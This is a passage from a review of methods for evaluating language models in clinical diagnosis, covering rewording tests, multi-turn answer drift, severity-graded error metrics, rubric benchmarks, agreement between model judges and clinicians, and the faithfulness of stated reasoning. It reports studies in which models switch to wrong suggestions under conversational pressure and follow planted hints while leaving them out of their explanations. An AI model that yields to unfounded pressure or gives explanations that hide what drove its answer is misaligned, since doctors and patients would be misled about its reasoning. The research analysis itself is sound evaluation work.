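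One remedy was to have the model paraphrase the question before answering. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but often because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. That would be worse for a doctor, who can act more safely on "I don't know" than on a wrong diagnosis.

There is less evidence on recent models. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian clinicians must follow, such as vaccination schedules and prescribing conditions. In a side experiment in July 2026, ten of the models answered reworded questions consistently 67% to 93% of the time. The experiment used only 15 questions, so each model was inconsistent on one to five of them, and the benchmark's published code can't reproduce the result.

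Epstein also ran one model twice with identical inputs and found that 2.8% of the results differed. Any study of rewording needs this kind of baseline, because if a model's repeated runs already disagree 10% of the time, a flip rate of 12% is weak evidence that wording affects the answers. The hardware and software build also have to stay the same.

### Gender, tone and summaries

*The MedPerturb Dataset* compares how four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about 800 patient descriptions: can the patient manage at home, should they come in, and do they need a test, referral or other resource? Some descriptions swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the patient sound unsure, and some added exclamations and words like "really". Others turned written cases into conversations between two AI agents, or into summaries of those conversations.

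The researchers conclude that gender and tone affect models more than people. They measured this with mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original version predicts the answer to the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × ln[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum covers the four combinations of a yes or no to the original (a) and a yes or no to the altered version (b). Mutual information was higher for the students on nearly every comparison, but it also depends on how often the answer is yes. The models advised almost nobody to stay at home and recommended extra resources for almost everybody. A model that answers no to home care for 98 patients in 100 and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.10. A student who answers yes for half the patients and changes the answer for one in ten scores 0.37. Because the student scores higher despite changing more answers, the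 students' higher mutual information is weak evidence that the models flipped more often.

For the conversations and summaries, the researchers measured the share of recommendations that changed, which is the flip rate for a yes-or-no answer. The students' recommendations changed about 20% more than the models' did. Part of this may be disagreement between people, since no student saw two versions of the same patient and the students agreed only modestly with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). But disagreement alone doesn't explain why the students shifted toward home care, which they recommended over 30% more often after reading summaries.

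The students may have been right to change their answers. The simulated patient answered only the questions the simulated doctor asked. If the doctor never asked about recent operations, a summary of the breathless patient would leave out the knee replacement, making embolism less likely on the facts given. The summary would then differ in clinical content as well as format, and ignoring that difference would be a mistake.

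### Answers that drift during a conversation

Patients and doctors often suggest other explanations after the first answer. The breathless patient's daughter might ask whether it could be anxiety, then whether it could be a chest infection. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned medical exam questions and published clinical cases into conversations of this kind. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. Each later turn offered another wrong option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The conversation included the same options as the ordinary test, but spread them over several turns.

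A single switch counts as failure, so a small risk of switching at each turn adds up over the conversation. The 17 models' average accuracy on US licensing questions fell from 57% with all the options shown at once to 41% in conversation. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%. On the published cases, which are harder, Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 67% to 38%.

The models were worse at sticking with "none of the above" when every suggestion was wrong. On the published cases, GPT-5.2 kept that answer to the end only 49% of the time. Such a model might correctly reject one unfounded worry and then accept a later one.

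A follow-up question that adds no new information can change a model's answer. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, asking "Are you sure?" led each model to change 4% to 8% of its 376 answers. Accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point, because corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

### Changes that should alter the answer

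A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on all these tests, even if it still diagnosed pulmonary embolism after a CT scan had shown clear lung arteries.

*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 52 invented patients. Each model diagnosed every patient in four versions, three times per version, and always gave clinically equivalent diagnoses for the same patient. Subedi then added irrelevant remarks to ten of the cases, such as a patient comparing abdominal pain to "stepping on a Lego barefoot". Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases and GPT-4o in three. With ten cases, a rate of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 69%, so the study can't show which model is steadier. It does show that a model can be perfectly consistent under mild rewording and still change its diagnosis when irrelevant remarks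 are added.

To test the effect of relevant information, Subedi wrote nine variants of only two cases. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in seven of the nine and Gemini in five. Two physicians rated six of Gemini's responses and five of GPT-4o's as appropriate. Since Gemini changed only five diagnoses, at least one of its appropriate responses kept the original diagnosis. The models' ratings differ by only one response, which is too little to rank them.

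Both models moved towards pulmonary embolism when a CT scan showed one. But Gemini changed its diagnosis from a heart attack to musculoskeletal back pain after reading that the patient had recently lifted something heavy, despite blood markers of heart damage. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis from acute bronchitis to an asthma attack because the patient had asthma in childhood. The heavy lifting and the childhood asthma were relevant, but the models gave them too much weight.

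Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale with exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the above", so that a model had to change its answer to stay correct. All eight models often failed. When the researchers left out the new option and told the models to say if nothing fitted, most of the models responded correctly less than 40% of the time.

Epstein tested responsiveness by asking each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the governing rule. With the rule, the model corrected 684 of its 765 wrong answers (89%). Only 26 of about 2,630 right answers became wrong, about 1%, which is less than the 2.8% of answers that differed between identical runs. The test was easy because the rule sometimes contained the answer word for word, which a real patient's record rarely does.

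### Measuring steadiness and responsiveness together

Guo and colleagues measured both properties in one experiment. After a model had correctly answered "none of the above", they offered it either the right answer or another wrong one, and recorded how often it switched.

| Model | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 93% | 73 |
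| GPT-4o | 53% | 94% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 93% | 34 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 47% | 47% | 0 |

*Results on the published clinical cases.*

The first three models look equally good if judged only by how often they accepted the right answer. Qwen-3 32B accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, so its switching did not depend on whether the suggestion was correct. The difference between the two rates is a useful summary because a model that always switches and one that never switches both score zero. But a model that accepts 20% of wrong suggestions and 90% of right ones has the same difference as one that accepts 0% and 70%, even though the first will adopt more wrong diagnoses and the second will miss more corrections. Reporting both rates preserves this distinction.

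A hospital could build the same kind of test from its own cases by writing down the expected answer to each version before running the model. For the breathless patient, whose first diagnosis is embolism, the list might look like this:

| Change to the record | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| "Short of breath" replaces "breathless" | None |
| The medicines appear in a different order | None |
| The patient collects vintage teacups | None |
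| The CT scan shows no clot | Embolism no longer comes first |
| The left calf is swollen | Embolism stays first and becomes more likely |

The first three rows give the flip rate, and the fourth gives the share of necessary changes that the model makes. That share should count only changes to a suitable new diagnosis, since replacing embolism with a migraine would also be a flip. The last row needs a different measure because a swollen calf strengthens the existing diagnosis, so a model will answer embolism whether or not it takes the swelling into account. Running each version 20 times and comparing how often embolism appears could show whether the swelling affects the model's answers.

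### Who decides which details matter

Someone has to sort the changes into these groups, and the sorting affects the result. One of Subedi's examples of an irrelevant remark is that the patient has just returned from a yoga retreat in Sedona. This is irrelevant to most complaints, but if the patient is breathless, it may point to a recent long flight, which is a risk factor for clots. Gender can also matter when a patient is breathless, because a woman may be taking a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen, which raises the risk of clots.

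Expert review removes some of these problems. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns study finds* describes a test in which researchers replaced the correct option in 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert agreed that this was the only correct choice in just 68. If some of Wen and colleagues' altered questions were ambiguous in the same way, some of the apparent failures were defensible answers.

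A single expert can also be wrong. One general practitioner wrote all the answers for *AusClinBench*, and for a question about preventing the return of rheumatic fever he relied on a 2017 review. The national guideline had since changed, so the benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current recommendation. Epstein later corrected the answer.

A sounder procedure would have at least two clinicians from the relevant specialty label each change independently, without seeing any model's output. They would agree on the teacups and the CT scan but might well disagree on the yoga retreat. Versions they disagree on don't belong in the flip rate or the measure of responsiveness, because a model that changes its answer there may be doing what one of the clinicians would have done.

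## Judging whether a prediction is clinically relevant

Clinicians who disagree about which details should change a diagnosis will sometimes also disagree about which diagnosis is correct. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Foresight* while testing a small language model of the same name. The model's vocabulary consists mainly of medical concepts. It reads a patient's past disorders, findings, drugs and procedures in order and predicts what comes next.

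Five clinicians invented 34 patient histories, and Foresight forecast five disorders for each. The clinicians often disagreed about which forecast was most correct, so the researchers asked whether each one was relevant. They argue that judging relevance is also closer to practice, because doctors consider and treat several possible diagnoses at once, whereas an exam question has a single best answer. Embolism, pneumonia and heart failure are all relevant before the breathless patient is scanned, although probably only one is correct.

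The clinicians judged 97% of the top-ranked forecasts relevant and 88% of all five forecasts taken together. Their agreement with one another was 86%. Foresight was much less accurate when tested against real records. When it forecast a disorder new to the patient, its first choice appeared in the record within 30 days only 30% of the time. The two tests used different patients, but the figures don't conflict, because a forecast can be relevant and still be wrong, such as a forecast of embolism for a patient whose scan turns out clear.

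### What a high relevance rating leaves out

Relevance depends on importance as well as plausibility. Kraljevic and colleagues point out that Foresight tends to predict probable events over urgent ones. In their example, the model forecasts cataracts for an elderly patient with crushing chest pain, which is plausible at that age but irrelevant to the chest pain.

Rating each forecast separately also doesn't penalise omissions. For the breathless patient, a list of pneumonia, heart failure, collapsed lung, asthma and anaemia might score 100%, although it omits embolism. Near-duplicates can also raise the score. In one published example, the four of Foresight's five forecasts that counted as relevant were hydrocephalus and one of its forms, normal pressure hydrocephalus, and dementia and one of its causes, Alzheimer's disease.

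Much of the 86% agreement could be due to chance. If 88% of all ratings were "relevant" and the clinicians assigned them at random, two clinicians would still agree 79% of the time. If the 86% is the share of matching pairs, kappa is only about 0.34. The study also didn't compare the model's predictions with a simple baseline, such as a list of the most common disorders for the patient's age, so it can't show how much of the 97% came from the model's use of the patient's history.

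Later forecasting models have mostly been tested by again comparing their predictions with patients' records. Kraljevic, Au Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting*, tested Foresight 2 on the new disorders recorded for patients over the following month. GPT-4-turbo, instructed to accept synonyms and similar diseases, decided whether each forecast matched a recorded disorder, and one clinician checked its matching. Precision for the top five forecasts was 0.90, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4-turbo's own forecasts. The test included only patients with at least five different disorders in that month, which makes a match more likely. InterGenEHR+ relied on clinicians' ratings instead, because its patients are fictional and have no later records.

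### Rating the whole output

The simplest way to score relevance is to ask clinicians to rate a model's output. They should rate independently, without knowing which model wrote it, on a scale whose levels have fixed meanings. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that ties each level to what the reader should do next. Twelve physicians used it to rate 840 model outputs from six tasks, including answers to medication questions and notes written from consultations.

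| Risk level | Action | Invented example for the breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1, none | No expert review needed | "Short of breath" replaces "breathless" |
| 2, low | Review optional | The note dates the operation a day early |
| 3, moderate | Review required | The note leaves out the swollen calf |
| 4, high | Rewrite required | The note reports a clot after a clear scan |

This kind of rating can be used even when no reference text exists. But a single grade doesn't identify what went wrong, so the physicians also listed the errors. Outputs at level 1 averaged 0.14 errors, and those at level 4 averaged 3.24. Nearly half of the errors were fabricated claims. These figures don't measure how often models err in ordinary use, because Aali and colleagues instructed the models to introduce errors of varying severity.

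Clinicians can also rate severity before seeing any model's answers. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists and a radiology resident judged what would happen if a doctor acted on each wrong option in a set of questions. They didn't know which options the models had chosen. Their ratings measure how harmful a mistake is, separately from how often models make it, and other researchers can reuse the ratings for new models.

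### Counting errors by severity

Clinicians can grade each error so that an error count distinguishes the mistakes that matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), two doctors checked every sentence of 450 machine-written notes against the consultation transcripts. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

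| Error | Number | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the note that the transcript did not support | 191 of 12,999 | 84 (44%) |
| Relevant transcript sentence that the note left out | 1,712 of 49,590 | 286 (17%) |

Omissions outnumbered unsupported sentences nine to one overall, but a little over three to one among major errors. The average note had about four errors, of which 0.8 were major. Grading errors by severity also helps developers compare versions. One set of revised instructions reduced major and minor omissions but slightly increased unsupported statements. Most of the added statements were minor errors, so the change was probably worth making.

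Researchers have automated this approach mainly for radiology reports. GREEN, a widely used metric, has a language model compare a report with a radiologist's version and count significant and insignificant errors. Its instructions, which *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces, list six types of error:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
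- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference lacks
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

When Li and colleagues ran GREEN on their 400 pairs of chest X-ray passages, harmful changes averaged 74.3 out of 100 and harmless ones 74.8. The harmful pairs contained more unchanged text, which may have raised their scores, but a metric meant to measure clinical significance should have separated the two groups. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues that no single number can do this, because a serious error and a trivial one may lower the score by the same amount. It proposes marking each discrepancy in the text and labelling it significant or insignificant.

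*CRIMSON* (2026) keeps a single score but gives errors different weights. Its four levels, developed with cardiothoracic radiologists, run from urgent findings to expected or benign ones. The weights can determine which report scores higher. Suppose one report misses an embolism and another misses three small lung nodules that need follow-up. If a report loses 4 points for an urgent error and 2 for a non-urgent but actionable one, the first report loses 4 points and the second loses 6. If an urgent error loses 10 points instead, the first report scores lower than the second.

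*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) scores reports without choosing weights. A language model splits both reports into single findings, matches those that concern the same abnormality and grades the differences. Each finding is critical, urgent, notable or routine, and the main score is the number of errors above routine. That score counts a missed embolism and a missed nodule as one error each, so the metric also reports results for critical and urgent findings separately.

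The importance of a finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. RadMatch treats leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error if the doctor suspected an embolism, because that sentence answers the doctor's question, but as routine if the scan was for something else. CRIMSON would miss this omission because, according to Corbière and colleagues, it grades only abnormal findings.

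To test RadMatch, a language model rewrote 100 CT reports in three versions each, inserting up to seven errors meant to be significant into each version. Two radiologists independently read every version. They logged 1,582 errors over 600 readings but rated only 29% of them significant, which is fewer than one per reading. The model evidently applied a broader definition of significance than the radiologists did. When radiologists later audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. This figure may overstate how well the metric performs, because confirming a decision already on the screen is easier than finding the error unaided.

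Corbière and colleagues then scored models that write CT reports. Most made a larger number of significant errors than a fixed template that describes a normal scan without looking at the images. The models reported some real findings but added more unsupported ones. A doctor would still not want the template, since it would miss every embolism. A report that never detects disease can therefore have a lower error count than one that does, so hospitals should look at missed and invented findings separately.

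### Marking against a rubric

Evaluators can also score an output against a rubric, which allows more than one good answer. HealthBench, the best-known example in medicine, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Answers gain points for desirable behaviour and lose them for undesirable behaviour. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria each answer meets, and the final score is the net points divided by the points available.

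A rubric for the breathless patient's question to a chatbot might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises emergency assessment for a possible clot | +10 |
| Names the recent operation as a risk factor | +6 |
| Mentions other possible causes | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Tells the patient to wait and see | −9 |

An answer that only sends the patient to hospital gets 10 of the 25 available points, or 40%, while one that meets the next three criteria but never mentions urgency gets 60%. If the second answer also tells the patient to wait, its score falls to 24%. Good marks on minor criteria can make up for missing the most important one, unless the rubric includes a large enough penalty for the mistake.

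Good rubrics are expensive to write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it, at a total cost of around 1.6 million yuan. A hospital could write rubrics for a few dozen high-risk situations, but hardly for every patient.

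### A score that ignores answers below a threshold

Zheng and colleagues found that models met 60% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those specific to the case. To stop generic points from adding up to a respectable score, they created CACS@k, which gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than k criteria. If an answer meets s of N criteria, its credit is

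CACS@k = max(0, s − k + 1) ÷ (N − k + 1)

Zheng and colleagues calibrated the threshold k on cases that physicians had answered and scored, and set it at 10 of 30 criteria. An answer that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores 1 ÷ 21 = 4.8%, and one that meets 18 scores 9 ÷ 21 = 42.9%.

Suppose two models each answer two cases and meet an average of nine criteria per case, or 30%. The first meets 18 criteria on one case and none on the other, so its CACS@10 is the average of 42.9 and 0, or 21.4. The second meets nine criteria on both cases and scores 0.

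The paper first called this measure the Clinically Applicable Consistency Score and presented it as rewarding models that consistently produce usable answers. A later version renames it the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score. The new name is more accurate, because the formula never compares two answers to the same case and so can't measure repeatability. It doesn't reward evenness across cases either. When two models meet the same average number of criteria, the one with more uneven results never scores lower and often scores higher. A hospital that took "consistency" literally could therefore have chosen the more uneven model. HealthBench's worst-at-k score does penalise variation between runs, because it uses the worst of several answers to the same question.

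The formula also explains much of a gap that Zheng and colleagues emphasise, between the 52.1% of criteria that GPT-5.2 met and its CACS@10 of 32.9%. Because the formula subtracts nine criteria from every answer, including the good ones, a model that met 52.1% of the criteria on every case would score 31.6%. GPT-5.2's score is so close to this that few of its answers can have fallen far below the threshold of ten criteria.

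The 11 models ranked in the same order by CACS@10 as by the simple share of criteria met. The threshold is more useful for finding individual failures. On 160 of the 2,500 cases, no model met ten criteria. In one of these cases, a patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation caused by the treatment, and every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps.

All 30 criteria count equally, so an answer can pass without meeting the most important one. For example, an answer about the breathless patient would get 14% if it met 12 criteria on history, explanation and follow-up but never suggested a scan. A safer rule would give no credit to any answer that fails a criterion clinicians have marked as essential.

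### How often clinicians agree

Each of these scores depends on clinicians' judgements, and their agreement varies widely with the task.

| Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five clinicians in Kraljevic and colleagues' study of Foresight | Whether a forecast is relevant | 86% |
| Physicians in Aali and colleagues' study | Risk level, from 1 to 4 | Alpha 0.85 |
| The same physicians | Safe (levels 1–2) or unsafe (3–4) | Alpha 0.75 |
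| Two groups of physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro-F1 0.77 |
| Six radiologists, analysed by Li and colleagues | Number of significant errors of each type | Correlation 0.12 to 0.55 |

*Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The measures are not comparable with one another.*

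Aali and colleagues' alpha of 0.85 probably overstates how well physicians would agree on ordinary outputs. The outputs they rated deliberately included model-generated errors of every severity, and physicians agree more easily when some outputs are clearly dangerous and others clearly fine. Agreement also varied by task, from 0.94 for Spanish translations of hospital summaries to 0.56 for patients' questions shortened to 15 words or fewer. Physicians may reasonably disagree about which details to leave out of such a short question.

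The low correlations between radiologists come from ReXVal, a dataset in which they compared 50 reference reports with four alternatives each and counted the errors. Counts for a single type of error are small, which tends to lower correlations. But the radiologists didn't record why they considered an error significant, so nobody can resolve their disagreements. Researchers often validate new metrics against these counts.

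Clear criteria help only up to a point. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave sensible general advice, but many criteria required specifics, such as the exact signs that should send the patient to hospital. The two groups of physicians disagreed on whether general advice was enough, and their macro-F1 on that answer was only 0.25. A criterion such as "advises calling an ambulance if chest pain lasts more than 15 minutes" would leave less room for disagreement than "gives clear safety advice".

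### How well model judges match clinicians

Since clinicians can't read every output, most rubric benchmarks use a model as the judge. Zheng and colleagues tested three such judges on 82,500 decisions that physicians had also made. GPT-5.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.76 against two groups of physicians. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.78 without special training and 0.83 after training on physicians' decisions.

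GPT-5.1 was also stricter than the physicians, marking 37% of the criteria as met while the two physician groups marked 51% and 54%. Benchmark scores therefore depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.1 with the trained judge, the share of criteria met changed by an average of 8.7 percentage points per model. GPT-5.2 stayed first, but one of the top three models changed.

A judge's overall score can improve even as the judge misses more unsafe outputs. Aali and colleagues trained GPT-4o to grade risk, using examples that models had generated and labelled. Its F1 on the four risk levels rose from 0.55 to 0.59, but the share of unsafe outputs that it passed as safe also rose, from 17% to 21%. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe outputs stayed at about 84% because it raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that uses a judge to decide which notes a doctor must read would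 probably prefer the untrained version.

### Whether a model judge agrees with itself

A model judge can also grade the same text differently on different runs. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models grade 122 short patient summaries written by medical students. Each model graded every summary five times on a six-part rubric, at a temperature of zero. Two experts had already graded the summaries and agreed on a score for each part.

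| Judge and instructions | ICC | Fleiss' kappa | Scores matching the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, rubric only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, rubric only | 0.92 | 0.59 | 58% |
| Mistral Large, rubric and explained examples | 0.97 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, rubric only | 0.88 | 0.32 | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, rubric and explained examples | 0.92 | 0.52 | 60% |

Every ICC in the study was at least 0.88, yet Mistral 7B's kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Stadler and colleagues suggest that such gaps reflect a systematic bias in the models' scoring. That seems unlikely, because a judge that always scored one point too high would do so on every run and still agree with itself perfectly. A better explanation is that the ICC describes the average of five runs, which is steadier than any one of them. The standard conversion to a single run is

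ICC for one run = ICC₅ ÷ (5 − 4 × ICC₅)

An ICC of 0.88 for five runs corresponds to 0.59 for a single run, and 0.92 corresponds to 0.70, so an evaluator who runs the judge once gets the lower reliability. The ICC also treats a disagreement between scores of 0 and 1 as smaller than one between 0 and 2, whereas Fleiss' kappa counts all disagreements equally.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent judge, giving the same score on every run when it had only the rubric, but it was not the most accurate. It matched the experts' scores about as often as Mistral 7B with examples, whose scores often changed between runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it can't correct a judge that applies the rubric differently from clinicians. All four models graded students' work, and the newest dates from 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer judges or for clinical notes.

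### The ceiling that disagreement sets

No score can be shown to match clinicians better than their own disagreements allow. Suppose each clinician gives the right verdict on relevance with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The 86% agreement in the Foresight study would mean that a perfect metric matches any one clinician only about 92% of the time. If a new metric matched one clinician 97% of the time, it would probably reflect that clinician's habits as well as their good judgement.

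A trained judge can agree with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other, so agreement between clinicians is not a ceiling on its performance, although papers often use it as one. Zheng and colleagues' judge had a macro-F1 of 0.84 against one group of physicians and 0.81 against the other, while the two groups had a macro-F1 of 0.77 against each other. Training a judge on many physicians' decisions can average out some of their individual errors.

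A panel's majority vote is more accurate than one clinician's judgment only when disagreements are mistakes. In that case, if each clinician is right 92% of the time, a majority of three is right about 98% of the time. But doctors can have good reasons to disagree, for example about whether to restart an anticoagulant after a bleeding ulcer, and a majority vote would treat one opinion as the only right answer. When the five clinicians split three to two on Foresight's forecasts, 62% of those forecasts still counted as relevant. Reporting the split would have been more informative.

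Judging errors can also bias a score that has a threshold. Suppose an answer meets nine of 30 criteria and a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time. On average, the judge will miss about one of the nine and wrongly credit about two of the other 21, for a count of 10.2. An answer that deserves no credit under CACS@10 will therefore often get some. On the full benchmark, Baichuan M3 scored 27.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 26.9, a gap far smaller than the shift from changing the judge.

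## Whether the same answer rests on sound clinical reasoning

A model may diagnose pulmonary embolism in all ten runs on the same patient, but the doctor also needs to know whether the reasoning behind the diagnosis is sound. A model that reaches the right diagnosis from an irrelevant detail will look just as consistent on this patient and may misdiagnose the next one.

### What clinicians mean by clinical reasoning

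*Clinical Reasoning* (Gruppen, 2016) describes a cycle in which the physician forms a picture of the problem from medical knowledge and the first information about the patient, uses it to decide what to find out next, and then revises it. The cycle repeats until the physician is confident enough to make a diagnosis or act. With the breathless patient, the physician gathers the findings, weighs embolism against pneumonia and heart failure, orders a CT scan, re-ranks the possible diagnoses when the result arrives, and chooses a treatment.

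Clinical reasoning has no generally accepted definition, and many papers on the subject never define it. *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, a scoping review, notes that some researchers have described it as a process and others as an outcome.

Clinical reasoning is also hard to score. An examiner can mark the steps that led to a diagnosis because the diagnosis can be right or wrong, but Gruppen points out that physicians can make plausible arguments for very different treatments. Performance also depends heavily on the problem, so doing well on one case does little to predict success on the next, even when both patients have the same diagnosis. A few good explanations about blood clots are therefore weak evidence of how a model reasons about anything else.

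Trained raters don't always agree either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the available tools, including IDEA, which scores the reasoning in medical students' admission notes. IDEA's raters reached intraclass correlations of only 0.53 to 0.64, but raters using a revised version reached 0.84.

### The answer, the explanation and the process

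Suppose a hospital attaches a form headed "Pulmonary embolism risk assessment" to every surgical patient's record. One model diagnoses a patient with embolism because she had a knee replacement six days ago, and another because the words "pulmonary embolism" appear on the form. Given the same record ten times, both diagnose embolism every time. Both also explain that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot, since explanations of embolism usually mention that. The difference appears only when a later surgical patient has pneumonia and the second model diagnoses embolism again.

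A measure of reasoning can assess the final answer, the explanation the model writes, or the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects that process.

| What is measured | Test on the breathless patient | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Compare it with the CT scan | Whether the surgery or the form led to it |
| The written explanation | Ask clinicians whether the reasons support embolism | Whether those reasons affected the answer |
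| The process | Remove the surgery, then the form, and see whether the answer changes | Whether the explanation would satisfy a clinician |

Models sometimes follow irrelevant cues without mentioning them. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned it in about half. An explicit hint is much stronger than a heading on a form, so these rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary cues. But a doctor could not have told from most of the explanations that the hint had influenced the answer.

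*MedQA-MM* (2026) points out that finding a cue in the record doesn't prove that the model used it. The same cue can also be legitimate in one question and irrelevant in another. *MedEinst* (2026) tests which details a model uses by pairing cases that share most of their details but differ in the decisive findings, and therefore in the correct diagnosis. A model that relies on the shared details will give the same diagnosis for both.

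### Removing the stated reasons one at a time

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested the faithfulness of the reasons models gave for their answers. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

Faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

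If a model cites five reasons for embolism and its answer changes only when the researchers delete the mention of surgery, the score is 1/5, or 0.20. The study's average was 0.23, so removing a cited concept usually left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues removed steps of reasoning instead, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer.

Low scores don't necessarily mean the stated reasons were false. Suppose the breathless patient has had surgery, has a swollen calf and a low oxygen level, and became breathless suddenly. Deleting any one of these leaves three others pointing to a clot, so the answer doesn't change and the score is 0, even if the model used all four. A doctor's diagnosis wouldn't change either. Jiang and colleagues make a similar objection to Afolabi and colleagues' method, which can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information available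 elsewhere. Removing several concepts at once would help, as would measuring how much the probability of embolism falls instead of whether the answer changes.

In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini had to pick the likely finding in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The five reasons it gave included DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency. Bolla and colleagues count both as genuine causes of the model's answer because removing them changed it. But neither appears in the case as the paper summarises it, so it is not clear what the researchers deleted. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and hypoparathyroidism restates the answer option it chose.

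### Does consistency go with unfaithful reasoning?

Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded the share of runs that gave the same answer. Across the 900 combinations of model and question, more consistent answers tended to have lower faithfulness scores (Spearman correlation −0.466). The pattern held within each of the six models. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut.

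That is possible, but random variation between runs could produce the same correlation even if no model uses shortcuts. If a model answers embolism on 70% of runs and pneumonia on 30%, deleting an irrelevant word would appear to change the answer 42% of the time. If a model always answers embolism, the deletion would never appear to change the answer. Inconsistent models therefore get higher faithfulness scores by chance. The same random variation can also inflate flip rates in rewording tests.

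Random variation could account for much of the average faithfulness score of 23%. The models gave their usual answer on an average of 88% of runs, which implies that up to about 22% of repeated answers would differ with nothing removed from the question. The paper doesn't report repeating the unaltered question as a control, or which temperature the researchers used for the altered questions. At a temperature of zero, random variation would have less effect.

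The same problem affects the finding that correct answers had lower faithfulness scores than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40), because models tend to vary more on the questions they get wrong. Results for very consistent answers are more informative because those answers rarely change by chance. When MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer on at least 95% of runs, removing a cited concept changed its answer only about 4% of the time. The answer may not have depended on the stated reasons, or the remaining reasons may have been enough to support it.

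### The same answer with different reasons

Bolla and colleagues then compared the models with one another. On average, two models gave the same answer to 81% of the questions, but the overlap between the concepts they cited was only 0.088. The overlap is a Jaccard index:

Overlap = concepts in both lists ÷ concepts in either list

Two lists of five that share one concept score 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11, so the average pair shared less than one.

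Differences in wording probably explain part of the low overlap, as with text-similarity scores. "Recent knee replacement" and "postoperative state" are the same reason, but the paper describes no step for merging synonyms. Repeated answers from the same model support this explanation. When a model answered the same question several times, its lists of reasons overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14, about as little as lists from two different models.

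Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used a better method to compare the concepts in a patient's record with those in a model's reasoning. A program first converted each medical term to a code from a standard vocabulary, so "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" counted as one concept. The same step would show how much of the 0.088 comes from wording.

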